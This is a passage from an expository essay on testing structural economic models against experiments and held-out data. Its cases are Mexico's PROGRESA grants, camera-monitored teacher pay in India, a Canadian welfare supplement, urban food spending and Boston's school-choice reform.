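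The measured effects are also uncertain because the groups were small. A rough calculation that treats every child as independent gives the 3.8-point effect for boys a 95 percent margin of about 8 points either way. The true effect could have been anywhere from slightly negative to about 12 points, the effect the model implied. For girls the margin is about 9 points. Children in the same village resemble one another, so the real margins are wider. Among children who were behind but had finished grade 6, the model predicted that about 39 of the 66 girls and 64 of the 96 boys would attend. The actual numbers were 34 and 56, and chance could explain either difference.

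Larger samples suggest that the effect for boys was bigger than 3.8 points. When Todd and Wolpin included families with land, the effects for boys were larger and tended to be similar to those for girls. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago measured an effect of 6.6 points, give or take about 5, for eligible boys aged 12 to 15 in a sample not limited to landless families (*Education Choices in Mexico*, 2010). The model's forecast for boys still looks too high, but perhaps not by as much as Todd and Wolpin's comparison implies.

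In *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, the economist John Rust (2014) considered the forecast a success and gave Wolpin "huge credit" for it. But he doubted that any parameter is truly invariant, and thought it still unclear whether structural models had made policy forecasts much more reliable.

### Is a peso of subsidy worth a peso of lost wages?

Attanasio and colleagues tested the step the forecast depends on. Their model, published in 2012, is simpler than Todd and Wolpin's in most ways. Each boy either studies or works until he is 17, and his family decides without considering his siblings or future births. At 18 he receives a payoff that depends on how many grades he has completed.

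Their important change was to let the grant and the wage have different effects. Leaving out everything else that matters to the decision,

value of school = γδ × grant,

value of work = δ × wage.

If γ is 1, a grant of 100 pesos has the same effect as a 100-peso fall in the wage, and a researcher can estimate δ from families who never received a grant. If γ is not 1, those families provide no evidence about γ, because their grant was always zero. Attanasio and colleagues therefore estimated the model using both treated and waiting villages.

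They estimated γ at about 4, with a standard error of 1.4 (1.0 in a version that allowed for differences between the villages before the program), and a statistical test firmly rejected a γ of 1. They then simulated a 44 percent cut in wages, about equal to the average grant. The cut raised enrollment by roughly 2 percentage points, less than half as much as the grant did.

Attanasio and colleagues then estimated the model on the waiting villages alone and assumed that γ was 1, as a forecaster would have had to do before the program.

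| Boys aged 10–16 | Average effect on enrollment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Measured in the experiment | 5.0 |
| Model estimated on both groups of villages | 4.7 |
| Model estimated on waiting villages only | 3.1 |

The model had already used the treated families' behavior when it produced the 4.7, so that figure is not a forecast. The 3.1 is a fair held-out test, and it is about 40 percent too low. The estimated effect of wages was more than three times as large in the waiting villages alone as in the combined data, and without that difference the 3.1 would have been four times too low. Such a large change in a preference parameter is a reason to doubt how well these data measure the response to wages.

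Attanasio and colleagues estimate that the program also raised children's wages by 6 percent in the treated villages, because fewer children were looking for work. Higher wages draw some children out of school, so including them lowers the forecast. Including them made little difference to the forecast from the model estimated on both groups but pushed the other forecast further below the measured effect. Todd and Wolpin assumed in their forecast that wages would not change. When they simulated a 25 percent rise in children's wages, it removed 15 percent of the program's gain in girls' schooling and 31 percent of the gain in boys'. A 6 percent rise would therefore explain only a small part of their error for boys.

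Todd and Wolpin's forecast for boys was too high. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that this forecast may have been poor because the model gave the grant and the wage the same effect. But if a grant affects families' choices more than an equal fall in wages does, that assumption should make the forecast too low, as it did in their own model. The two models must therefore differ in some other way that matters at least as much, such as how they treat children who stay at home or how they infer the wages of children who don't work.

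There are several possible reasons for a γ above 1, and they have different implications for forecasting. Attanasio and colleagues point out that money may be worth more to a family when the child is in school. In a simplified version of their example, a peso is worth 1 if the child is in school and θ if the child works. If Y is the family's other income, g the grant, w the wage and d the unpleasantness of work, the advantage of school over work is

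(Y + g) − [θ(Y + w) − d] = (1 − θ)Y + g − θw + d.

When θ is one-quarter, a grant of 100 pesos raises the advantage of school by 100, while a wage cut of 100 pesos raises it by only 25, so γ is 4.

In this case, however, a forecaster could predict the grant's effect without the treated families by using income and the wage together instead of the wage alone. The equation also implies that 100 pesos of other income adds 75. Together, the effects of more income and a lower wage come to 100, the same as the effect of the grant. Todd and Wolpin's argument starts with a substitution that changes both, replacing y with y + b and w with w − b. Attanasio and colleagues' estimated equation includes whether a family is poor enough to qualify but not its income, so they could not make this correction when forecasting from the waiting villages.

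Wolpin replied to Attanasio and colleagues in a 2013 book, *The Limits of Inference without Theory*. In Todd and Wolpin's summary, he argues that their model does not fully specify the problem parents are solving. It is therefore *observationally equivalent* to a model in which the program has no direct effect on utility, meaning that both fit any possible data equally well. On this view, a γ of 4 does not show that parents like or dislike the program itself, and researchers did not strictly need the treated families to estimate the model.

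The reply weakens one interpretation of γ, but it does not show that the wage alone can stand in for the grant, and it leaves out other reasons the two might differ. PROGRESA gave its checks to mothers, while a working child's wages might go to either parent or to the child. If mothers care more about schooling and have more say over money they receive themselves, a grant will increase schooling more than an equal fall in children's wages. A later study of food spending under the program also pointed to bargaining within the household. No family in the waiting villages had ever received such a check, so a forecaster would face the same problem as with the stigma of claiming welfare.

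The high γ could also come from an error in the estimated effect of wages. Suppose that villages near a city have higher wages for children and also better jobs for educated adults. Parents there lose more by sending a child to school but also value school more, so enrollment hardly falls as wages rise. A researcher would conclude that families barely respond to the cost of school. The grant would then seem unusually effective by comparison, even if parents treated a peso from the grant the same as a peso of wages. Attanasio and colleagues acknowledge that both their estimates and Todd and Wolpin's depend on wages differing because of the demand for labor and not because of families' preferences.

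The evidence therefore only partly supports the assumption that a subsidy works like lower wages. It gave a reasonable forecast for girls, but the experiment was too small to show clearly how wrong the forecast for boys was. Neither team could check the assumption before the program started, and relaxing it greatly changed what the data seemed to show about families' preferences.

### Spending the same money differently

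The experiment tested only one schedule of payments, so both teams used their models to predict the effects of other schedules. Todd and Wolpin simulated each program as if it had existed throughout the parents' marriage.

| Program | Average grades completed, girls | Average grades completed, boys | Cost per family (pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.29 | 6.42 | 0 |
| Original payments | 6.83 | 6.96 | 26,096 |
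| Original payments, grades 6–9 only | 6.67 | 6.79 | 15,691 |
| Grades 6–9 only, payments 43% higher | 6.97 | 7.07 | 25,193 |
| Double payments | 7.30 | 7.44 | 59,956 |
| 30,000 pesos for finishing grade 9 | 6.50 | 6.58 | 36,996 |
| 5,000 pesos a year, no conditions | 6.41 | 6.53 | 237,000 |

In the model, dropping the payments for grades 3 to 5 without raising the others cuts the program's effect on schooling by about 30 percent, even though almost all children attend those grades anyway. The money for a younger child also makes it easier for the family to do without an older child's wage. Families with one child lose none of the gain in schooling, while those with five or more lose about 35 percent of it.

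If the government instead used the savings to raise payments in grades 6 to 9, the gain in schooling would be about 25 percent larger than under the original program, at slightly lower cost. The share of girls finishing grade 9 would rise from 26 to 29 percent, and the share of boys from 28 to 32 percent. Families whose children leave school before grade 6 would no longer receive anything.

Attanasio and colleagues simulated a similar change, moving money from the primary grades to the secondary ones at the same total cost. Their model predicts that the effect on older boys' enrollment would nearly double, with no loss among younger boys. The two forecasts use different measures of schooling, but both predict a substantial improvement. According to Todd and Wolpin, the models also give similar predictions for doubling the payments.

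This agreement is some evidence for the forecasts, because the models differ in whose interests parents consider, what children can do and which families the researchers used. It is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would be, since both models describe the same villages and depend on the same kind of variation in wages. If both models are wrong about how older children respond to larger payments, their forecasts could easily be similar and still be wrong.

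Economists have disagreed about how much of this forecast depends on the models. Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro suggested that it can already be seen in the experiment's results by age, because the payments had little effect on younger children and a large effect on older ones. Todd and Wolpin replied that the forecast also requires knowing how older children would respond to payments larger than anyone had received, which no simple summary of the experiment provides. The experiment supports the claim that removing the early payments would cause few younger children to leave school. The predicted effect of raising payments in the later grades by 43 percent is an extrapolation that relies mostly on the models.

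A government can test such a forecast by changing the payments. Attanasio and colleagues reported in 2010 that Mexico was piloting two versions of the program that had no primary school grants but larger secondary school grants.

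## Three more tests: teacher pay, welfare exits and food spending

Nobody in the Mexican waiting villages had received a school grant, so Todd and Wolpin had to infer families' response to one from their response to wages. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) instead estimated their model on the group that received the incentive, teachers in India whose pay depended on how many days they came to work. They then forecast the attendance of teachers on a flat salary.

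### Teachers paid by the day

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, runs small village schools with one teacher and about 20 children each. A school doesn't open when its teacher is absent. In 2003 the charity chose 60 of 120 schools at random for a new way of paying teachers. Seven schools closed before the scheme began, leaving 57 that used the new scheme and 56 that paid teachers a flat salary of 1,000 rupees a month.

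In the 57 schools, a child photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day with a camera that recorded the time. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. The teacher's monthly pay in rupees was

pay = 500 + 50 × max(0, days − 10).

A teacher who came for 20 days earned 1,000 rupees, the same as the flat salary, and one who came for 10 days or fewer earned 500. Over the next two and a half years, inspectors who arrived unannounced found 21 percent of these teachers absent, compared with 42 percent of those on the flat salary.

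The trial alone does not show how much of this difference came from the money and how much from the cameras, which also let the charity see exactly who had stayed away. It does not predict attendance under another pay rule either. Duflo and colleagues needed a model for both, and they could not use data from the flat-salary teachers to estimate how teachers respond to money, because those teachers earned the same whether they came or not.

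Under the new rule, the reward for coming to work changes during the month. Suppose a month has 26 working days and a teacher has come on only 5 of the first 21. Even if he comes every remaining day, he will reach only 10 days and earn the same 500 rupees. On the first day of the next month the count starts again, and coming to work can once more raise his pay. Duflo and colleagues found that teachers who had not passed ten days were 19 percentage points more likely to come on the first day of the new month than on the last day of the old one, while teachers who had passed ten days were equally likely to come on both.

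In the model, a teacher goes to school on a given day if

βG > μ + ε.

Here G is the money value to the teacher of one more day on his record, and β is the weight he gives each rupee. μ is the average value of a day away from school, net of any pleasure he takes in teaching and the scolding he risks by staying away. The random term ε covers things like illness. Once a teacher has ten days, another day is worth 50 rupees. Before that, its value depends on his chances of passing ten, which the model calculates by working backward from the end of the month.

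Duflo and colleagues forecast the attendance of teachers on the flat salary by setting the bonus in their model to zero. They tried eight versions of the model, which differ in how they treat shocks that last several days and differences between teachers. The table gives the predicted number of days attended per month, out of about 22 on which teachers could choose whether to attend.

| Version | New pay rule (actual 17.2) | Flat salary (actual 12.9) | Later pay rule (actual 17.4) |
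|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All teachers alike | 17.2 | 1.3 | 21.5 |
| 2. Each teacher has his own μ | 17.3 | 7.0 | 20.0 |
| 3. All alike, lasting shocks | 16.9 | 1.4 | 21.5 |
| 4. μ varies by month, lasting shocks | 16.3 | 1.2 | 21.6 |
| 5. Two types of teacher, lasting shocks | 16.8 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| 6. μ varies and depends on yesterday's attendance | 18.4 | 9.8 | 20.2 |
| 7. As 6, using only days near the change of month | 17.6 | 11.3 | 19.3 |
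| 8. As 6, with test scores and local attendance | 18.2 | 10.6 | 19.9 |

### Two explanations of the same attendance

All eight versions of the model come within about 1.2 days of actual attendance under the pay rule used to estimate them. Version 1 fits best, but it predicts that teachers on a flat salary would hardly ever come to school.

Its parameter values explain the error. In version 1, β is 0.049 and μ is 1.564, in units of the typical size of ε. For a teacher with ten days on his record, the bonus is worth 0.049 × 50 = 2.45, well above 1.564, so he comes on 81 percent of days. Without the bonus he would come on 6 percent, or about 1.3 days a month. In version 5, a rupee counts about a quarter as much, and most teachers slightly prefer coming to staying away (average μ is −0.428). A typical teacher then comes on roughly 85 percent of days with the bonus and 65 percent without it.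 The treated teachers' average attendance is therefore about equally consistent with teachers who dislike the job and come for the bonus and with teachers who would mostly come anyway.

Version 1 probably overstates the effect of money because it treats each day's shock as unrelated to the last. A teacher who is ill for two weeks falls short of ten days and then stays away because he is still ill, but the model attributes his absence to the lost bonus. Duflo and colleagues suspected this confusion. Allowing for lasting shocks did not make the forecast accurate until they also added a second type of teacher, 2.4 percent of the total, who strongly prefers to stay away.

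They conclude that models with both lasting shocks and differences between teachers forecast well. Version 4 has both and made the worst forecast of all, so a researcher could not have used this rule to decide which version to trust before seeing the flat-salary teachers' attendance. Assuming that pay makes no difference gives a simple baseline forecast of 17.2 days for these teachers, which is off by 4.3 days. Versions 1 to 4 do worse than this baseline, and versions 5 to 8 do better.

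The exact match in version 5 is less impressive than it looks. Duflo and colleagues could compare each version with the flat-salary teachers' attendance as they developed the model, and version 8 uses some of that attendance as an input. The forecast also assumes that the cameras alone had no effect. If the cameras themselves raised attendance, a correct model of the response to money would predict more than 12.9 days when the bonus is zero. Duflo and colleagues took the match as evidence that the cameras alone made little difference. But this conclusion depends on the model being right, because an error in the model could have cancelled out an effect of the cameras.

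A later change in pay gave them another test. In December 2006, after they had estimated the model in the first draft of their paper, the charity raised the minimum pay to 700 rupees and began paying 70 rupees for each day beyond 12. Version 5 again made the best forecast of the eight. It predicted that attendance would rise by 1.0 days, but attendance rose by only 0.2 from 17.2, so assuming no change would have been slightly more accurate. The other versions predicted rises of 1.7 to 5.3 days, so the result is stronger evidence against a large response to money than for the details of version 5.

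Raising the bonus by 10 percent would raise attendance by about 11 percent according to version 1, but by only 2 percent according to version 5. Using version 5, Duflo and colleagues calculated that the charity could get 17 days of attendance for 22 percent less money by paying 75 rupees for each day beyond 21. They caution that such forecasts may be less valid for pay rules that differ more from the ones they studied.

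### A job-search model in two Canadian provinces

In the 1990s, a Canadian trial called the Self-Sufficiency Project offered extra money to randomly chosen single parents in British Columbia and New Brunswick who had been on welfare for at least a year. Those who left welfare for a full-time job within 12 months could receive payments for up to three years, equal to half the difference between their earnings and a fixed ceiling. In British Columbia the ceiling was $37,000 a year, so a mother who earned $17,000 received another $10,000.

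Lise, Seitz and Smith (2006), in *Evaluating Search and Matching Models Using Experimental Data*, used the trial to test a textbook model of job search. They *calibrated* the model with data on single mothers who did not get the offer, choosing some parameters to reproduce known facts and borrowing others from earlier studies. They then forecast how quickly mothers with the offer would leave welfare.

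Each month, a mother in the model decides how hard to look for work. Search effort p costs her

cp^z,

where c sets the general level of the cost and z determines how steeply it rises. She searches up to the point where a little more effort costs as much as it is worth. If G is the value of a little more effort, that is, the extra chance of a job times what the job is worth to her, then

czp^(z−1) = G, so p = (G / cz)^(1/(z−1)).

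The supplement makes a job more valuable and so raises G. How much harder she then searches depends on z. If G doubles, effort rises by a factor of 2.3 when z is 1.85, but only 1.3 when z is 3.36.

Data on mothers without the offer provide almost no evidence about z, because for any z a researcher can choose a c that makes the model match how often these mothers find work. Lise and colleagues therefore took a z of 1.85 from estimates based on Danish data, and the weight people put on the future from an American study.

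The table shows by how many percentage points the offer reduced the share of mothers still on welfare.

| Months after the offer | British Columbia, predicted | British Columbia, actual | New Brunswick, predicted | New Brunswick, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 22.6 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 38.6 | 14.0 |
| 24 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 29.6 | 11.4 |
| 36 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 22.7 | 9.0 |
| 53 | 8.8 | 8.4 | 15.6 | 4.6 |

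In British Columbia the model overstated the effect in the first six months but was close after that. It also did well in a separate trial in Vancouver, where officials told new welfare recipients that they would qualify for the supplement if they stayed on welfare for a year. This gave them a reason to stay and raised the share still on welfare after 12 months by 3.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4, compared with the model's prediction of 4.3.

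In New Brunswick, the model predicted an effect more than twice the actual one at every point in the table. After a year, 63 percent of the mothers with the offer were still on welfare, compared with the predicted 38 percent.

Nobody could have predicted this failure from the model's fit to mothers without the offer. In New Brunswick, the model predicted that 76.7 percent of them would still be on welfare after a year, and 76.6 percent were. The one-year fit was worse in British Columbia, where the forecast succeeded. The model predicted 81.7 percent there, and the actual figure was 78.7 percent.

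Lise and colleagues then searched for the z that best fitted the mothers with the offer. In British Columbia it was 1.93, very close to the Danish figure. In New Brunswick it was 3.36, so doubling search effort multiplies its cost by about 10 instead of 3.6. The model then fits both groups in New Brunswick well, which they count as support for it there under different parameters, but they chose this z using the behavior they were trying to forecast. With a z of 1.5, the forecast would have failed in British Columbia too, even though the model would have fitted the mothers without the offer equally well. The success in British Columbia therefore depended on the borrowed Danish value, which happened to suit that province.

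The higher z could reflect something other than how burdensome mothers in New Brunswick found job hunting. In this version of the model, the supplement can change only search effort, so any other obstacle would look like a greater dislike of searching. If full-time jobs were scarce, for example, mothers might have searched much harder with little success. z is meant to describe how much people dislike searching, but it would then partly describe the local job market and change with it.

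The model also assumes that hours are fixed and that the supplement does not affect what working mothers earn. Among mothers in British Columbia who had jobs after a year, average monthly earnings were similar, at $1,010 with the offer and $970 without. But those with the offer worked 123 hours a month at $8.44 an hour, compared with 106 hours at $10.37. The model was therefore right about earnings but left out the longer hours and lower wages, which offset each other. Some of the difference in wages may reflect who took a job, since the offer brought more mothers into work.

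A small trial cannot test what would happen if a government made the offer to everyone. Many more people would then compete for the same jobs, and some would get work at the expense of others. Lise and colleagues used the model to study this in a companion paper on British Columbia and found that accounting for competition for jobs and changes in wages reversed the trial's conclusion about whether the program was worth its cost.

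### Food spending when the money goes to mothers

The models of teachers and welfare recipients describe individuals. Economists often model a family the same way, as a single agent with one set of preferences, although Todd and Wolpin list this among the choices researchers disagree on. Some economists instead model a family as several people who either cooperate or don't. Angelucci and Attanasio (2013), in *The Demand for Food of Poor Urban Mexican Households*, found a case where the single-agent model predicted a change in the wrong direction.

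They studied Oportunidades, as PROGRESA was by then called, after it expanded to cities in 2002. They asked how families divided their spending once the program had made them richer. The standard tool is an *Engel curve*, which relates the share of spending on a good to total spending:

share = a + b × ln(total spending).

Poor families spend a larger share of their money on food than rich ones, so b is negative for food. Angelucci and Attanasio estimated it at −0.055 in the areas that would get the program, using data from before the payments began. The program raised total spending by about 4 percent, so the food share should have fallen by 0.055 × 0.04, or about 0.2 percentage points. b is positive for high-protein food such as meat, eggs and milk, so its share of food spending should have risen slightly.

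| Share of spending | Predicted change (percentage points) | Measured change (percentage points) | 95 percent margin of measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food in total spending | −0.4 to −0.2 | +1.8 | ±2.7 |
| High-protein food in food spending | +0.6 to +0.7 | +4.1 | ±1.8 |

The food share appears to have risen, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small fall. The result for high-protein food is much clearer. The measured change was about six times the predicted one. Studies of similar programs in Colombia, Ecuador, Nicaragua and rural Mexico also found that the food share did not fall as families grew richer.

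Unlike the village trial, the urban evaluation was not randomized. The program started in the poorest areas, so Angelucci and Attanasio matched families there with similar families elsewhere and compared how their spending changed. The results depend on how well this matching worked. As a check, they applied the method to families too well off to qualify, for whom the effect should be zero. The estimated effect was close to zero when they accounted for each state's economic growth, but about 15 percent when they did not.

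The Engel curves also changed. For high-protein food, b fell from 0.094 to 0.037 between 2002 and 2004 in areas with the program, but barely changed elsewhere. Angelucci and Attanasio concluded that the curve was not structural in Lucas's sense, because its parameters changed with the policy.

### One family, two sets of preferences

Their explanation is that the program pays mothers. If a family has one set of preferences, who receives the money should not matter. But giving the wife more of the income may give her more say if she and her husband want different things and bargain over spending.

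Suppose a husband would spend 60 percent of the family's money on food and his wife would spend 70 percent. If her views count for 30 percent of the decision, the family spends 63 percent. The program's payment makes the family slightly richer, which lowers each one's preferred share by 0.2 points, to 59.8 and 69.8 percent. If the payment also raises her weight in the decision to 50 percent, the family spends 64.8 percent. A forecaster who treated the family as one agent would predict a fall of 0.2 points, but the share rises by 1.8 points even though neither spouse's tastes have changed.

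The family's estimated preferences thus combine those of two people, much as the representative household's preferences in the macroeconomic models combine those of many. The policy changes how much weight each person's preferences get.

A competing explanation is that the classes on health and nutrition, which mothers had to attend to receive the payments, changed what they wanted to buy. Program officials often told Angelucci and Attanasio that the classes were not very effective. To separate the two explanations, they looked at 746 households headed by a single woman who earned at least 60 percent of the income. These women already controlled the spending, so the payments should not have changed anyone's bargaining power, but the women still had to attend the classes.

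For these households, the Engel curves predicted that the share of high-protein food would rise by 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the curve. The measured rise was 3.5 points. Angelucci and Attanasio concluded that the single-agent model works when a household has a single decision maker, and that this discredits the explanation based on classes.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The measured rise has a margin of about 5 points either way, so it is compatible with both no effect and the 4.1 points found among all families. If bargaining caused most of the increase, the effect should be much smaller for single women. The estimate is only slightly smaller, which fits better with the classes having changed mothers' tastes. The prediction and the measurement agree better in this group mainly because the prediction is higher, and the prediction is also imprecise.

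Data from before a program may give some indication that a family will not behave as one agent. Angelucci and Attanasio cite a 1998 study by Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori, who found that what couples buy depends on the wife's share of their income, even when total spending is the same. A forecaster could use these differences between couples to estimate how spending will change when a mother receives more of the money. But if wives who earn a larger share, or their husbands, also have different tastes, the comparison would misstate the effect of paying mothers.

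## Forecasts published before Boston changed its school choice rules

As they developed their model of teachers, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan could compare each version with the attendance it was supposed to forecast. Parag Pathak and Peng Shi could not do this in Boston because they published their forecasts before the outcome existed. In *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014), they predicted the results of new school choice rules before the January 31 deadline for families to submit their choices. They then compared the forecasts with what happened in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2018).

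### A shorter list of schools

Most children enter Boston's public schools in grade K1 or, a year later, in grade K2, when schooling becomes compulsory. Until 2013 the city had three zones with about 25 to 30 elementary schools each. A family could rank any school in its zone, any school within a mile of home and a few schools open to the whole city. The mayor wanted children to attend schools closer to home, partly to save money on buses. The city asked Pathak and Shi to forecast the effects of several plans before it picked one.

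The plan Boston adopted gives each family its own list of schools. The city sorts schools into tiers by test scores, and Tier 1 has the highest scores. A family can choose from all schools within a mile, the two closest in Tier 1, the four closest in Tiers 1 and 2, the six closest in Tiers 1 to 3, and a few others.

Under the new plan, a typical K1 applicant kept nine school options, lost sixteen and gained three. Families' top choices were less affected. About a third of the schools that K1 and K2 families had ranked in their top five were no longer available to them, and about a tenth of the top-five choices under the new plan were schools that the old plan would not have allowed. The reform therefore mainly tested whether a model can predict what people choose when options disappear, which is easier than predicting demand for something new, such as a railway that has not opened.

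### Why families could safely rank schools in their true order

Past rankings show what families want only if families list schools in the order they like them. Boston's assignment method, in use since 2005, makes it safe to do so. Each child first applies to their top choice. If a school has too many applicants, it gives priority to children who already attend, then to those with an older sibling there, and breaks ties by lottery number. It holds seats for the children at the top of this order and rejects the rest. Rejected children apply to their next choice, and that school compares them with the children it is already holding seats for, some of whom may now lose their place. The process ends when no child has another school to apply to.

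Suppose Maya likes the Adams school best and the Baker school second, and each has one seat. She applies to Adams and loses to a child with a better lottery number. She then applies to Baker, which is holding its seat for Leo. If her number is better than his, she gets the seat, just as she would have if she had ranked Baker first. Ranking Adams first therefore doesn't hurt her chances at Baker. If Baker's first offer had been final, Leo would have kept the seat and Maya would have had a reason to put Baker first. If she had, a researcher would have wrongly concluded from her ranking that she preferred Baker.

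The city's school guide told families to list schools in their true order, but some may not have trusted this advice. Before the reform, schools gave priority for half of their seats to children who lived within a mile. In their 2014 paper, Pathak and Shi noted that some families might have ranked nearby schools higher because they expected better odds there. The new plan dropped this priority, and the estimated extra appeal of a school within a mile then fell by two-thirds. Strategic ranking under the old rules would explain the fall, but the estimated dislike of distance rose at the same time, and the two effects are hard to separate.

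### Two choice models and a rule of thumb

Pathak and Shi used the same logit formula that McFadden's team had used for San Francisco's trains. A school's utility depends on its distance from home, whether the child or a sibling already attends, its test scores, its racial makeup and whether it has a suitable program for a child learning English. The weights on some of these vary with the family's race and neighborhood income. Each school also has its own constant, which covers qualities such as its reputation. Pathak and Shi estimated the model from the 2013 rankings of 6,627 children.

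The estimates show the trade-offs families make. In a simpler version of the model, based on 2012 data, a family choosing between two programs that differ only in that one is a mile farther away would pick the closer one 60 percent of the time. The average family would accept about 5 extra miles of distance to send a child to a sibling's school and about 10 to keep a child in the same program.

A *mixed logit* model also allows families with the same recorded traits to care differently about distance, test scores and the other features, so it lacks the IIA property that caused the problem with the red and blue buses. Estimating it took too long to finish before the reform. In January 2014, Pathak and Shi therefore published complete forecasts from the simpler logit model and their baseline predictor, but only the design of the mixed logit model.

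The baseline was a rule of thumb with no parameters to estimate. It assumed that children already in a school wanted to stay in their program or, failing that, in their school. Families next preferred a sibling's school and then, for children learning English, a program designed for English learners. After that, they preferred schools in a better tier and, within a tier, closer schools. City staff had used similar ideas in their own analysis.

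The researchers also wrote that if this rule predicted better than the choice models, that would be a reason to rethink using such models for this kind of forecast. The city's new website displayed each school's tier, and previous brochures had not included comparable information. If families simply followed the way the city presented its schools, the rule would do better than it had on older data and might even beat the choice models.

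For each grade and each of 14 neighborhoods, they forecast three outcomes that had mattered in the city's debate. *Access to quality* is the average chance that children would get into a Tier 1 or Tier 2 school if they ranked all the available ones first. The other two are the average walking distance to the assigned school and the number of children left without a school after the main assignment round.

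These outcomes depend on who applies as well as on what families want. If 50 more families in a neighborhood apply, more children will miss out even if preferences stay the same. Pathak and Shi therefore had to forecast the applicants too. They projected the number of applicants from four years of data and drew the new applicants' characteristics from the previous year's applicants. They used the previous year's seats both for the forecasts and for calculating the actual outcomes, so the comparison leaves out any error from changes in capacity.

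### The rule of thumb held its own in one grade

The table shows the typical error in a neighborhood. Pathak and Shi squared each neighborhood's error, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Grade and outcome | Rule of thumb | Logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1, access to quality (percentage points) | 26 | 13 | 13 |
| K1, distance (miles) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
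| K1, children without a school | 30 | 22 | 21 |
| K2, access to quality (percentage points) | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| K2, distance (miles) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| K2, children without a school | 34 | 41 | 40 |

The choice models were clearly more accurate than the rule of thumb in K1. In K2 the rule of thumb was slightly better on two outcomes and about equal on the third. The K2 result was surprising because in a trial run that used 2012 data to forecast 2013, the logit model's error for K2 access was 5 points and the rule's was 31.

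The K2 forecasts were also far too confident. If the logit model and its applicant forecast had been right, the typical error in the number of children without a school would have been about 7 per neighborhood, not 41. The actual number fell inside the model's 95 percent range in only 2 of the 14 neighborhoods.

The published figures show that the logit model underestimated how many children would be left without a school. It predicted about 97 K2 children citywide, with fewer than 11 in each neighborhood except East Boston. A typical error of 41 is possible only if the true numbers were mostly much higher. The rule of thumb came closer, predicting about 201, but it assumes that families crowd into the same few top-tier schools, which they did not do.

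### Wrong applicants or wrong preferences?

Because Boston's reform was not a randomized trial, the applicants of 2014 could differ from those of 2013. A forecast might therefore be wrong because it mispredicted who would apply or which schools families would prefer. Pathak and Shi separated these two sources of error by replacing one part of the forecast at a time with the actual data.

| Typical error in a neighborhood | K1 access (points) | K2 access (points) | K1 without a school | K2 without a school |
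|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, forecast applicants | 13 | 15 | 22 | 41 |
| Logit, actual applicants | 5 | 12 | 7 | 14 |
| Logit refitted to 2014 choices, actual applicants | 7 | 13 | 7 | 14 |
| Rule of thumb, actual applicants | 22 | 22 | 8 | 15 |
| Actual choices, forecast number of applicants | 8 | 10 | 22 | 15 |

With the actual applicants, the logit model was more accurate than the rule of thumb on every outcome in both grades, although only narrowly for children without a school. Its error for distance was 0.15 miles in K1 and 0.08 in K2, compared with 0.21 and 0.15 for the rule of thumb. Refitting the model to choices made under the new plan did not improve these forecasts. If the reform had changed what families wanted in a way that mattered for these outcomes, the refitted model should have done better.

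The rule's error for K2 access rose from 13 to 22 points when it was given the correct applicants, because its earlier good result had depended on two errors that offset each other. The rule made good schools look too hard to get into by predicting that everyone would choose them. The applicant forecast had about 250 too few K2 children, which probably had the opposite effect.

The last row of the table shows the error caused by the wrong number of applicants when the choices are real. In K1 it accounts for the whole error of 22 children. In K2 it produces an error of 15, well short of the full 41, so the forecast was probably also wrong about what kind of children would apply.

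The forecast was wrong in several ways. It predicted that 1,482 children would move up to K2 from within the system, but 2,051 did. Pathak and Shi had assumed that these children would keep the same program code from one grade to the next. The city sometimes changed the codes, which the researchers thought they might have foreseen. The number of new applicants to the two grades had grown for several years, but it came to 4,188 instead of the predicted 4,848. Only 15 percent of K2 applicants qualified for programs for English learners, instead of the predicted 31 percent, because another office had introduced a new language test. Even the staff who worked with the researchers had not expected the test to have this effect.

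It is unclear what kind of forecasting error the shortage of new applicants reflects. If Boston simply had fewer young children, the error was in an auxiliary input. But if families had moved to charter schools, private schools or the suburbs, they were making a choice that a fuller structural model might have predicted. Pathak and Shi had no data that could distinguish these explanations. They treated the decision to apply as an input, so the test of their preference model left out what may have been a failure to predict preferences.

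### What stayed stable

Pathak and Shi also used the actual applicants to test how well each method predicted the rankings themselves.

| Error (%) | Rule of thumb | Logit | Logit refitted to 2014 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1, first choices guessed wrongly | 59 | 54 | 49 |
| K2, first choices guessed wrongly | 33 | 32 | 31 |
| K1, first choices credited to the wrong school | 41 | 20 | 18 |
| K2, first choices credited to the wrong school | 22 | 15 | 12 |

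The first two rows count wrong guesses about individual children. The last two give the percentage of first choices that would have to move to another school for each school's predicted share in a neighborhood to match its actual share.

The rule of thumb predicted individual choices almost as well as the logit model but was much worse at predicting the share of families who would choose each school. Suppose 40 percent of the families in a neighborhood prefer one school and 30 percent prefer each of two others. A forecaster who names the most popular school for every family is right 40 percent of the time, which is the best anyone can do without knowing more about each family. But the same forecast predicts no applicants for the other two schools. A city needs the shares to plan seats, and the logit model provides them because it predicts a probability for every school.

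The researchers tested the refitted model on the same choices they had fitted it to, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even so, it did only slightly better than the model from before the reform.

Individual preference parameters changed more than this suggests. The baseline weight on distance went from −0.40 to −0.56, and the extra appeal of programs for English learners fell by more than half, perhaps because the new test had changed who was classified as an English learner. In the paper's 2017 version, Pathak and Shi concluded that the models were "indeed 'structural.'" In the 2018 version, they claimed only that the models capture stable components of preferences, and acknowledged statistically significant changes in the estimates. As in the retirement study, different weights can give similar forecasts, so accurate forecasts do not show that the parameters pass a strict test of invariance.

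The rankings also contradict the idea that families followed the tiers on the website. The rule of thumb predicted that more than half of families would put a Tier 1 school first, but fewer than 35 percent did, close to the logit model's prediction. Pathak and Shi could have used the interpretation they had published in advance to treat the rule's success in K2 as evidence that presentation drives choices. They avoided that mistake because they could look at the choices as well as the outcomes.

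### Would the city have chosen a different plan?

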